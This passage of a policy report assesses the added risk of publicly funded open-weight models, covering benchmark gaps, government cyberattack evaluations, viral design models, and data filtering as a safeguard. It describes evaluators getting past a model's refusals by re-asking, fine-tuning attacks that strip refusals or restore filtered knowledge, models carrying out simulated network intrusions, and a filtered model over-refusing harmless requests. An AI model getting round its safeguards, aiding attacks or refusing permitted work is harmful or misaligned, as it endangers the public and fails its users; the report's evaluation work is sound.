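| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | No score |
| EuroLLM-22B | EuroLLM | 22 billion | No score |

K2 Horizon, from the state-backed Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, is the only publicly supported model with a score in this comparison. MBZUAI calls it the largest fully open release in the history of AI, but it was not yet fully open when the weights came out. The model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, states that the training data and code will follow. The card also claims that K2 Horizon matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on tasks such as tool use and long workflows. GLM-5.3 is only twice its size but leads it by 14 points on the index. The claim may still hold on the benchmarks MBZUAI chose, which differ from those in the index, but the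 index is a safer guide because it is independent.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B also scores slightly higher than K2 Horizon, though it has less than a tenth as many parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 54 gigabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who cannot run Kimi therefore still has a small commercial model that is about as good as the best public model that has a score.

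The Swiss model has no score because Artificial Analysis had no way to run it. Artificial Analysis' page on the 2025 version, *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*, lists the reason as "No publicly available API", meaning that no public service let outside programs send the model questions. Public AI offers such a service for the smaller Apertus, and Artificial Analysis has measured that model's speed and price, but not its intelligence.

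Scores from other versions of the index cannot replace the missing ones. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 54 on an earlier version in April 2026. Its successor scores 30 on the current version, which shows only that the tests became harder.

The Swiss team does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models, so a low score would not surprise them. In a statement published by EPFL, Imanol Schlag describes the goal as "trustworthy, transparent AI" that organisations can build on, and says it becomes more capable with every release. Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years". The gap may therefore narrow, though the commercial models are improving too.

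### The European models on shared tests

*EuroLLM-22B* provides the best direct comparison. It reports results for the EuroLLM team's own model, the first Apertus and several popular open-weight models, all run by the team on the same benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, GPQA-Diamond graduate-level science, MATH-500 school and early university mathematics, and HumanEval the writing of short computer programs. All scores are percentages from that paper.

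| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 41.9 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.8 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.8 | 49.4 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.4 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 67.4 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B-A3B | 76.7 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 75.0 |

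Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta published in July 2024, beats the much larger Apertus on eight of the team's ten English benchmarks. EuroLLM-22B came out 17 months after Llama-3.1-8B and is only slightly ahead of it overall. Llama-3.1-8B was not the best open-weight model even at the time.

GPQA-Diamond is the benchmark most relevant to biological and chemical misuse, because it requires advanced scientific knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right, and Apertus and EuroLLM both score close to that. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it the same test in April 2026. CAISI let DeepSeek reason at length before answering and the EuroLLM team did not let its model do so, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but reasoning time is unlikely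 to account for a difference of more than 60 points.

The EuroLLM team had an interest in looking good beside Apertus, and it used other AI models to grade the answers. Neither fact undermines the main result, since the team reports that its own model scored far below Qwen, Mistral and the larger Llama. The results probably also understate Qwen's ability, because it was tested in non-reasoning mode and couldn't work through a problem before answering. EuroLLM-22B did better at translation, coming first or close to it on two of the three tests for EU languages.

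OLMo shows that a fully open model doesn't have to be this far behind. It beat every other model in the table at programming, including the commercial ones, and scored twice as high as Apertus in mathematics. It was weaker on the science questions, where all the commercial models except the smallest Llama did better.

These results are for the first Apertus. Swiss AI claims that version 1.5 performs about as well as other models of its size, and its new thinking mode and better tool use make that more plausible than it was in 2025. No outside group has yet published a comparison of Apertus 1.5 with Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek.

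### How far the best open models trail the closed ones

The strongest downloadable models are themselves some months behind the best hosted ones. CAISI (2026) put the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro at about eight months, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

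*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI chose the values of model ability and task difficulty that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields, giving each field equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converted ability to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, this lead means GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

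CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Some of these were private, so no developer could have trained a model on the questions. CAISI assesses rival countries' AI, so it may be biased toward finding that they are behind. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

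Other measures show smaller gaps. Artificial Analysis put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with scores of 54 and 60. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute cites outside data that put the general gap at 4 to 8 months, and reports that it had narrowed over two years. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 of 6 to 12 months.

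Part of the disagreement about the lag comes from averaging over fields with very different gaps. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI measured scores of 74 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 79 for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek scored an estimated 32 per cent, GPT-5.5 71 and Opus 46. An attacker who downloads a model therefore gives up little scientific knowledge but a good deal of hacking ability.

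### What the strongest open models can do in cyberattacks

The most detailed tests of open-weight models that governments have published are of cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the gap as the number of months between the release of a new open model and that of the earlier closed model that did about as well.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen of them suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. China's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

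In the second part, models attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, got. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as an older model that was behind the frontier in cyber ability even when it was new.

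AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has few such networks to test on. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows the next step. The estimate also covers only past progress. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. Matching Opus 4.6 does not show that open models will repeat those jumps after the same delay.

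Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI examined the model between those dates in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
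| Full control achieved, out of 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the leading US models did on about half of the tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an overall US score of 76 per cent.

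Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the test network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access and directs it to. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks are harder, because The Last Ones has no defenders or alarms, and a failed attempt against a real company might lead it to fix the weakness being exploited.

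Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a non-government evaluation, reports similar results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On a harder suite, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed solutions.

Both governments tested the US models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions of those models block many hacking requests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. So an attacker who cannot defeat a closed model's safeguards may get more help from a weaker open model, even without retraining it.

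AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised rates. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek would therefore cost as much as one with Opus. AISI rented the open models from other providers, so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 does better at general work than at hacking. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi little about attacks. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may simply have trained its model less on security tasks. If the explanation is right, public builders who train on other models' answers, as EuroLLM did, would also produce models that gain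 general skills faster than hacking skills.

AISI and CAISI have published no such tests of Apertus, EuroLLM or K2 Horizon. The first Apertus failed more than half of a set of short programming exercises, so it is very unlikely to be able to carry out a 32-step network attack, though attackers could use it for easier work such as writing phishing emails. It is less clear whether K2 Horizon could carry out the attack, because its builders advertise its skill with tools and long tasks, which the attack requires. Its weights are already public.

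### Biology, where the evidence is thinner

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and diagnosing failed experiments. The strongest downloadable models have probably reached a similar level, since open models trail the best models by only months and DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the frontier on science questions. This is an inference, because AISI and CAISI's recent studies of named open-weight models did not measure help with biological weapons.

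OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss compared it with other open models and found at most a slight advance. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because all of these models are old. It still shows that open models already had substantial capability in biology before the current public models came out.

A good score on written questions does not mean that a model can get a beginner through real laboratory work. In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the full series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

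Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have erased the difference. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the true success rate with AI could still be about double the rate without it, which would matter for a catastrophic harm even from a low starting point.

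The volunteers also used models from mid-2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since, so the trial is weak evidence about a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is better evidence about the European public models, which do worse on science questions than the models the volunteers used. If leading models from 2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in the lab, Apertus and EuroLLM probably would not either. A more skilled attacker might get more help from a model, but the trial did not test that.

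### If companies stop publishing their best models

All of this assumes that companies keep publishing strong weights. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all became more cautious about this in 2026.

Some developers are keeping back their largest models or removing particular abilities, but there is not yet evidence of a general retreat from releasing weights. The November comparison by Artificial Analysis includes open-weight models from ten companies in China, the United States and France, including the American companies Thinking Machines, Reflection and Nvidia. Moonshot was still publishing the weights of top-ranked models months after two governments had reported that Kimi K3 would help with attacks.

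However, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the next open model in the table by 13 points, so a decision by that one company could slow progress in the most capable open models for some time.

Even a complete withdrawal would not make today's public models the most dangerous ones available. Nobody can recall weights already released, so the baseline would stay where it is. A public model would have to pass Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 46 before it added to the general capability already available, and K2 Horizon is 28 points below that score.

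If companies stopped publishing models, and a public builder two years behind them kept improving at its old pace, its model would match the last commercial release after about two years. The danger would begin after that, because each later version would give attackers something new and no other open model would be about to catch up. Under the marginal-risk method, even a small lead could then add considerable risk, since the wait for a rival would be indefinite instead of a few months.

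In computer security this could happen sooner. Defenders can use newer closed models to find and fix the flaws that the last open model could exploit, so an ageing model becomes less useful to attackers even though its test scores stay the same. Even a slightly better public model might find flaws that the older one could not.

If companies stopped releasing new open models, public developers that learn from or build on them, as EuroLLM and the European Commission did, would also progress more slowly. They would need more of their own data and computing power to improve at the same rate.

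If several companies followed Tencent and reduced their models' hacking ability before release, the best downloadable models could stop getting better at hacking while their general scores kept rising. A public builder that made no such reduction might then publish the most capable downloadable model for cyberattacks, even if it ranked well below the top of the general index. The Swiss team's choice not to lower Apertus's scores on a test of hazardous knowledge has little effect while stronger models are freely available, but it would need to be reassessed if companies stopped releasing such models.

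The EUROPA consortium's planned model, with more than 400 billion parameters, is the European project most likely to face this problem. K2 Horizon is almost that large and scores 18, so size alone will not make the European model match the best open models.

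## What published data, training recipes and language coverage add

A model can score below other models on every general test and still add something new, such as a cheaper training recipe or coverage of a language or scientific field that companies neglect. Evaluators need to compare these additions with what people already had, separately from the model's general performance.

### Training recipes and checkpoints

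The Swiss team changed several standard parts of the training process for Apertus and published what it learned. It first trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time. The most helpful changes were a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts each weight) and a new activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). Hernández-Cano and colleagues then combined these with smaller changes in a 3-billion-parameter model, which needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a standard Llama-style model to reach the same training error.

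The Swiss team also tested the recipe against OLMo 2. Because OLMo's developers had published their data and code, the team could train its own models on exactly the same text in the same order. Its 1-billion-parameter model matched OLMo's training error with 46 per cent fewer tokens, and its 7-billion-parameter model did so with 30 per cent fewer.

Fewer tokens mean less computing. A common rule of thumb is:

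*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the team's estimate of 6.74 × 10^24. The main training run used about 6 million processor-hours. If the recipe also saved 30 per cent at that size, a team using the standard recipe would have needed about 8.6 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the run would have cost $17 million instead of $12 million.

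The saving at full size is uncertain because the team did not train a 70-billion-parameter model the standard way for comparison, and the saving was smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Models usually improve noticeably near the end of training, when developers reduce the size of the adjustments to the model, but the larger Apertus did not. The team suspects that it made the adjustments too small from the start.

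Much of the Apertus training recipe was public anyway. Separate research papers describe the optimiser and the activation function, so a less detailed Apertus report would not have hidden them. OLMo's developers also publish their methods, and a later 32-billion-parameter OLMo far outscored the first Apertus, so anyone choosing a recipe to copy would probably start with OLMo's.

Published checkpoints save others computation as well as giving them knowledge. The Swiss team kept the size of its training adjustments steady for most of the run, which makes it easy to resume from a point in the middle. The team did this itself when it extended the run beyond the 9 trillion tokens first planned. An outsider can take a checkpoint from the steady phase and continue with different data, without repeating the millions of processor-hours already spent. But finished weights offer a similar saving, as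 the European Commission showed when it continued training Mixtral. Someone who wanted to add specialist knowledge would do better to start from a stronger model than the Swiss one.

### Whether computing power or know-how is scarcer

How much published data and training recipes add depends on who wants to train a model. A criminal group usually could not afford to train one even if the bill fell from $17 million to $12 million, so it would download a finished model instead.

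A university or government with a supercomputer can still lose time to problems that more hardware would not solve. The Apertus team did, though it trained on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 specialised processors in the Alps supercomputer. A fault in the processors' driver software made performance unpredictable, and a bug in the operating system crashed machines. The team also tried a less precise number format that sped up training by about 26 per cent, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the training error jumped and the team had to revert. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe these failures and their fixes, which could save another builder weeks of work.

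Other public builders and smaller companies therefore probably gain the most. A hostile state with a supercomputer could use the same advice, but it could also read OLMo's or start from the weights of a far stronger model, so the added risk from Apertus's advice looks small.

The same would not hold for a public model at the frontier, whose recipe might include methods that leading companies keep secret. Publishing such a recipe could have a longer-lasting effect than publishing the weights. A rival may overtake the model within months, but a method that cuts training costs by a third can also make the next model cheaper. An estimate of marginal risk that covers only the released model would leave out this effect.

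### Small languages and influence operations

Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but it did not learn all of them well. The amount of training text in each language roughly follows how much exists on the web. Only 149 languages appear in the post-training data, which teaches the model to converse, so there is little reason to expect fluent answers in most of the others.

Wider language coverage might help people who run influence operations and lack writers in the target language. Some operations already have native speakers, and anyone can use existing translation tools and other open models, so any gain depends on how much better Apertus writes than those alternatives. Hernández-Cano and colleagues provide some evidence from Romansh, a Swiss language with several written varieties. Apertus translated it better than Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters, making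 this one of the few areas where a public model added something.

Apertus was much better at reading Romansh than writing it. The team used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. In one variety of Romansh, the best Apertus result was 37.3 for translation into German and only 15.2 in the other direction. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that Apertus is weaker at writing Romansh, which is the skill a propagandist would need.

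In manual tests, the team's testers asked Apertus for disinformation in small languages and put considerable effort into the prompts. Common detectors of AI-written text consistently flagged Apertus's text but not text written by people. In the smallest languages and dialects, the output was good overall but contained enough odd phrasings and errors typical of a machine for human readers to spot it without software.

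This evidence is useful but thin. The team does not name the languages or the detectors, or give the number of texts. A detector protects readers only if a website runs it on posts in their language. Testers looking for machine-written text will also notice more than someone scrolling through a news feed. An operator with one native speaker could have that person correct the drafts, which takes less time than writing them.

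Medium-sized languages may be the most exposed. A model may write them well enough to fool readers, while websites may have too few users who speak them to justify paying for detectors and moderators. The published results cannot confirm this because they do not separate languages by size. They also predate Apertus 1.5, which its developers reviewed again for information operations.

The team's published Romansh training examples could help someone fine-tune a model to write more convincing propaganda, or just as well help a newspaper or university build a detector for Romansh.

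### Specialised models in biology

In biology, a small model can lead its field. Researchers at Chinese state laboratories and universities worked with Alibaba Cloud to build LucaVirus, which was trained on the genetic sequences of viruses instead of text. It has 1 billion parameters, an eighth as many as the smaller Apertus. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LucaVirus was 93.8 per cent accurate at identifying the stretches of genetic material that code for proteins, compared with 74.3 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a general model of DNA. LucaVirus's developers ran this comparison themselves, and Evo 2 was at a disadvantage because its developers had left many viruses out of its training data.

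LucaVirus is meant to help scientists find unknown viruses, predict how viruses will evolve and identify antibodies against new ones. Some of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both medicine and weapons. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert ranking in which the abilities to predict how viruses evade immunity and which species they can infect are among the most concerning for such models.

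LucaVirus makes predictions about sequences but does not give laboratory advice, so the people most able to misuse it are trained biologists with equipment. They already have public databases, published experiments and other models. Nobody has measured how much LucaVirus adds to these resources, and general rankings of language models cannot show this.

The New York Times (2026) reports that scientists at the Arc Institute in California used Evo, a specialised model, to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. They first trained the model further on a well-studied virus of this kind and about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo generated 700,000 candidate genomes, the scientists made 285 of them, and 16 produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus, though Oliver Crook, an Oxford chemist who was not involved, pointed out that the new viruses closely resembled natural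 ones. The experiment shows that a model can design a working virus, but not that it could design one that infects humans.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training dataset of 9 trillion DNA letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They left out of the dataset viruses that infect humans, along with similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. It is not established that Evo 2 was publicly funded.

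BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that, because of the exclusion, Evo 2 produced only random DNA when users asked it for sequences of the missing viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the exclusion also made the model worse at making predictions about human viruses. This is a drawback for vaccine researchers, who need those predictions.

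Pan and colleagues call the omission of viral data from training a "safety-driven blind spot" that leaves virologists without good models. To fill this gap, they trained LucaVirus on 15.7 million viral sequences. One developer's decision to leave out viral data therefore does not stop another from using it. It also does not stop users who have the model's weights from adding such data themselves. Hanke and colleagues cite research in which further training on viral data improved open models at tasks relevant to misuse.

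LucaVirus's developers chose a design that is better at interpreting sequences than at writing new ones, partly for biosecurity reasons. This makes the model less useful for designing a virus, but interpreting sequences includes making the kinds of predictions that worry experts.

*Protein Set Transformer* describes another viral model, whose developers kept human viruses in the training data. They judged the risk low because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the data infect people, so these probably had little influence on what the model learned. That is plausible for the released version, but it is the developers' own judgement.

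Hanke and colleagues cite a review of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguard against misuse. They also say that most of these models pose no substantial risk, which makes the figure less alarming. The difficulty is identifying the few that do pose a substantial risk before someone publishes them.

Public funders are well placed to review biological models for risk. Most developers of these models are academics, and a specialised model's purpose is usually clear from the grant application, whereas a general chatbot may pick up dangerous abilities that nobody planned. Hanke and colleagues propose a review before training if a model is likely to have a worrying ability or will use sensitive data about disease agents. Reviewers would weigh benefits as well as risks and could ask for changes to the data or the release plan.

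In July 2026 the US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy against high-risk life science research, but according to the New York Times it mostly does not cover work done on computers.

Governments also pay for the data. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* gives the example of the Joint Genome Institute, a US Department of Energy facility whose datasets have helped scientists study microbes. Such data is useful for training even if its owner never builds a model, so a funder that reviews only models would miss some of the capabilities it helps spread.

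### Replication and safety research

The openness that spreads these capabilities also lets other people check claims about them. In its comparison with OLMo, for example, the Swiss team needed OLMo's data to separate the effect of its recipe from the effect of different training text.

Published data also helps researchers explain why a safeguard fails. Apertus was trained with the Goldfish objective, which is meant to limit memorization, but it could still reproduce parts of the Bible and Shakespeare. The objective leaves some words out of training, choosing them based on the exact text just before each word. Websites break the lines of a poem differently, so a word left out in one copy may be kept in another, where the model can learn it. The Apertus team could work this out because it knew what was in the training data. It published the test passages, and outsiders can repeat the analysis.

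Some safety work needs a model's weights. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a way to search mixed DNA samples for features relevant to biosecurity, using small programs that read Evo 2's internal activity. The researchers relied on another group's open release but kept their own code and data private because of the risk of misuse, offering access on request after a review.

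### How far outsiders can audit Apertus

Supporters of fully open models say that outsiders can audit them, and Apertus seems a strong example. In September 2025 the European Open Source AI Index found that the Swiss team had released the training data and code for the first version, with good documentation for both.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, gave version 1.5 a more mixed review. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) grades the summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. The summary scored 54.24 per cent for transparency, a C, and 60.99 per cent for usefulness, a C+.

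The low grades come mainly from the section on data that the developers collected from websites themselves, which scored 2.35 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms with a ticked box that the team used crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, but gives no information about which sites the crawlers visited or when. The summary earned full marks for its account of public datasets and of how the team processed the data.

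AIAL graded a document without trying to rebuild the data, so a C does not mean that an audit is impossible. A specialist with enough storage can learn far more from the datasets and scripts than from an eight-page form. But a publisher cannot find out from the summary whether the Swiss crawlers copied its website, even though it has a right to an explanation.

The summary also shows a more serious problem for anyone checking the model for dangerous knowledge. It describes the training data as "fully transparent and reproducible", but lists the scripts for preparing version 1.5's text data as "soon to come". The team last updated the summary on 17 July 2026, the same month the weights went online. Until the scripts were released, outsiders could run and alter the new model but could not rebuild its training text or search it for material on weapons.

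## Safeguards that remain once weights are public

A safeguard is useful after download only if an attacker cannot switch it off or easily reverse it. Trained refusals do not meet that standard, because a person with modest skills and a rented machine can remove them. Tse and colleagues warn that an honest user can also erode them by accident when fine-tuning the model on harmless data. Developers can also keep hazardous text out of the training data, train the model to withstand tampering, supply filters for hosts to run, or track modified copies. The evidence is strongest for removing hazardous text from the training data.

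### Removing hazardous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns hazardous facts is safer to release. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute. They used harmless biology related to weapons as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

Their filter starts with a blocklist of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program searches every training document for these terms and keeps those with fewer than two, which is about 92 per cent of them. A classifier (a small model trained on 198,184 labelled texts) then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous knowledge, and the builder leaves out those that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation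 needed to train the builder's language model.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main phase of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. In the shorter final phase, they tried the blocklist alone, which dropped 9.36 per cent of documents, and the blocklist with the classifier, which dropped 4.96 per cent.

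The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours. The Swiss team trained Apertus on about 27 times as many tokens, so a similar filter running at the same rate would need nearly 80,000 processor-hours. That is a little over 1 per cent of what the main training run of the larger Apertus model used. Language would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. A blocklist of English terms would miss a virology paper in Russian or Korean, so a model as multilingual as Apertus would need lists in many languages.

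### What the filtered models knew and resisted

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filters and some without. They found no loss in unrelated abilities from the filters on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but had to fix the test first. Each question has four options, yet always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version that does not show the model the other options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The 46 per cent figure is a reason for caution about WMDP scores from any builder that uses the original questions.

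O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text over 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge. This matters because hospitals, newsrooms and parliaments are meant to adapt public models.

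The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands, but they argue that collecting good training text is harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would take more expertise to assemble. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, says it is unclear whether the need for such text is a serious obstacle.

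The filtered models were also weak by current standards, since the team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP biology questions right. A stronger model might piece together a missing fact from harmless text. The survey lists this as an open question, along with whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful article could stay in the training data without its unwanted passages. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The largest document-filtered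 model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the largest model was much smaller than Apertus.

The researchers could also still train the filtered models to refuse requests. After this training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

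Rathi and Radford also compared document filtering with unlearning, a group of methods that try to erase a topic after pretraining, and their results were again less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo token filtering as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) of EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, combined document filtering with a second measure. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text that the filter had removed, making the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to train the model on before it could predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives their results for models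 with about 1 billion parameters.

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, increasing it from 0.10 million tokens (about one novel) to 2.09 million (about 20 novels). It had little effect on general ability but somewhat reduced ability in biology. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest models, so it may keep growing with model size. Still, Glarou and Jaggi call these token counts small.

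These figures differ so much from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* mainly because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical article, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. A builder that claims its filter is durable should therefore specify what an attacker would have to recover.

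Filtering works better for some subjects than for others. According to the survey, one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering narrow scientific topics seems to work less well than filtering whole fields. The value of filtering is harder to judge in specialised biological models. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viruses left out of its training data can improve some worrying abilities, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a model trained without that knowledge might also program poorly.

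### When the missing knowledge comes from outside

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when answering from memory, but when they could read the relevant abstract, both they and the unfiltered model did well.

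O'Brien and colleagues think a filtered model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, because an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may need help understanding the paper or applying it to a failed experiment. Novices also have to know what to look for. Experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, so filtering could still hinder an attacker with internet access. The survey reports no known direct test of this in large models.

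The weakness matters more as public models improve. Apertus 1.5 can take in a long textbook at once and is better than its predecessor at using search engines. Even a filter that removed every hazardous document from the training data would therefore protect less than it would have in 2025.

### What Apertus filtered instead

The Swiss team also filtered its training data as a safeguard. Its 2025 filters removed toxic text, personal data and websites that had opted out. *Deep Ignorance* and the studies that followed provide evidence for filtering out weapons knowledge, which the team did not do.

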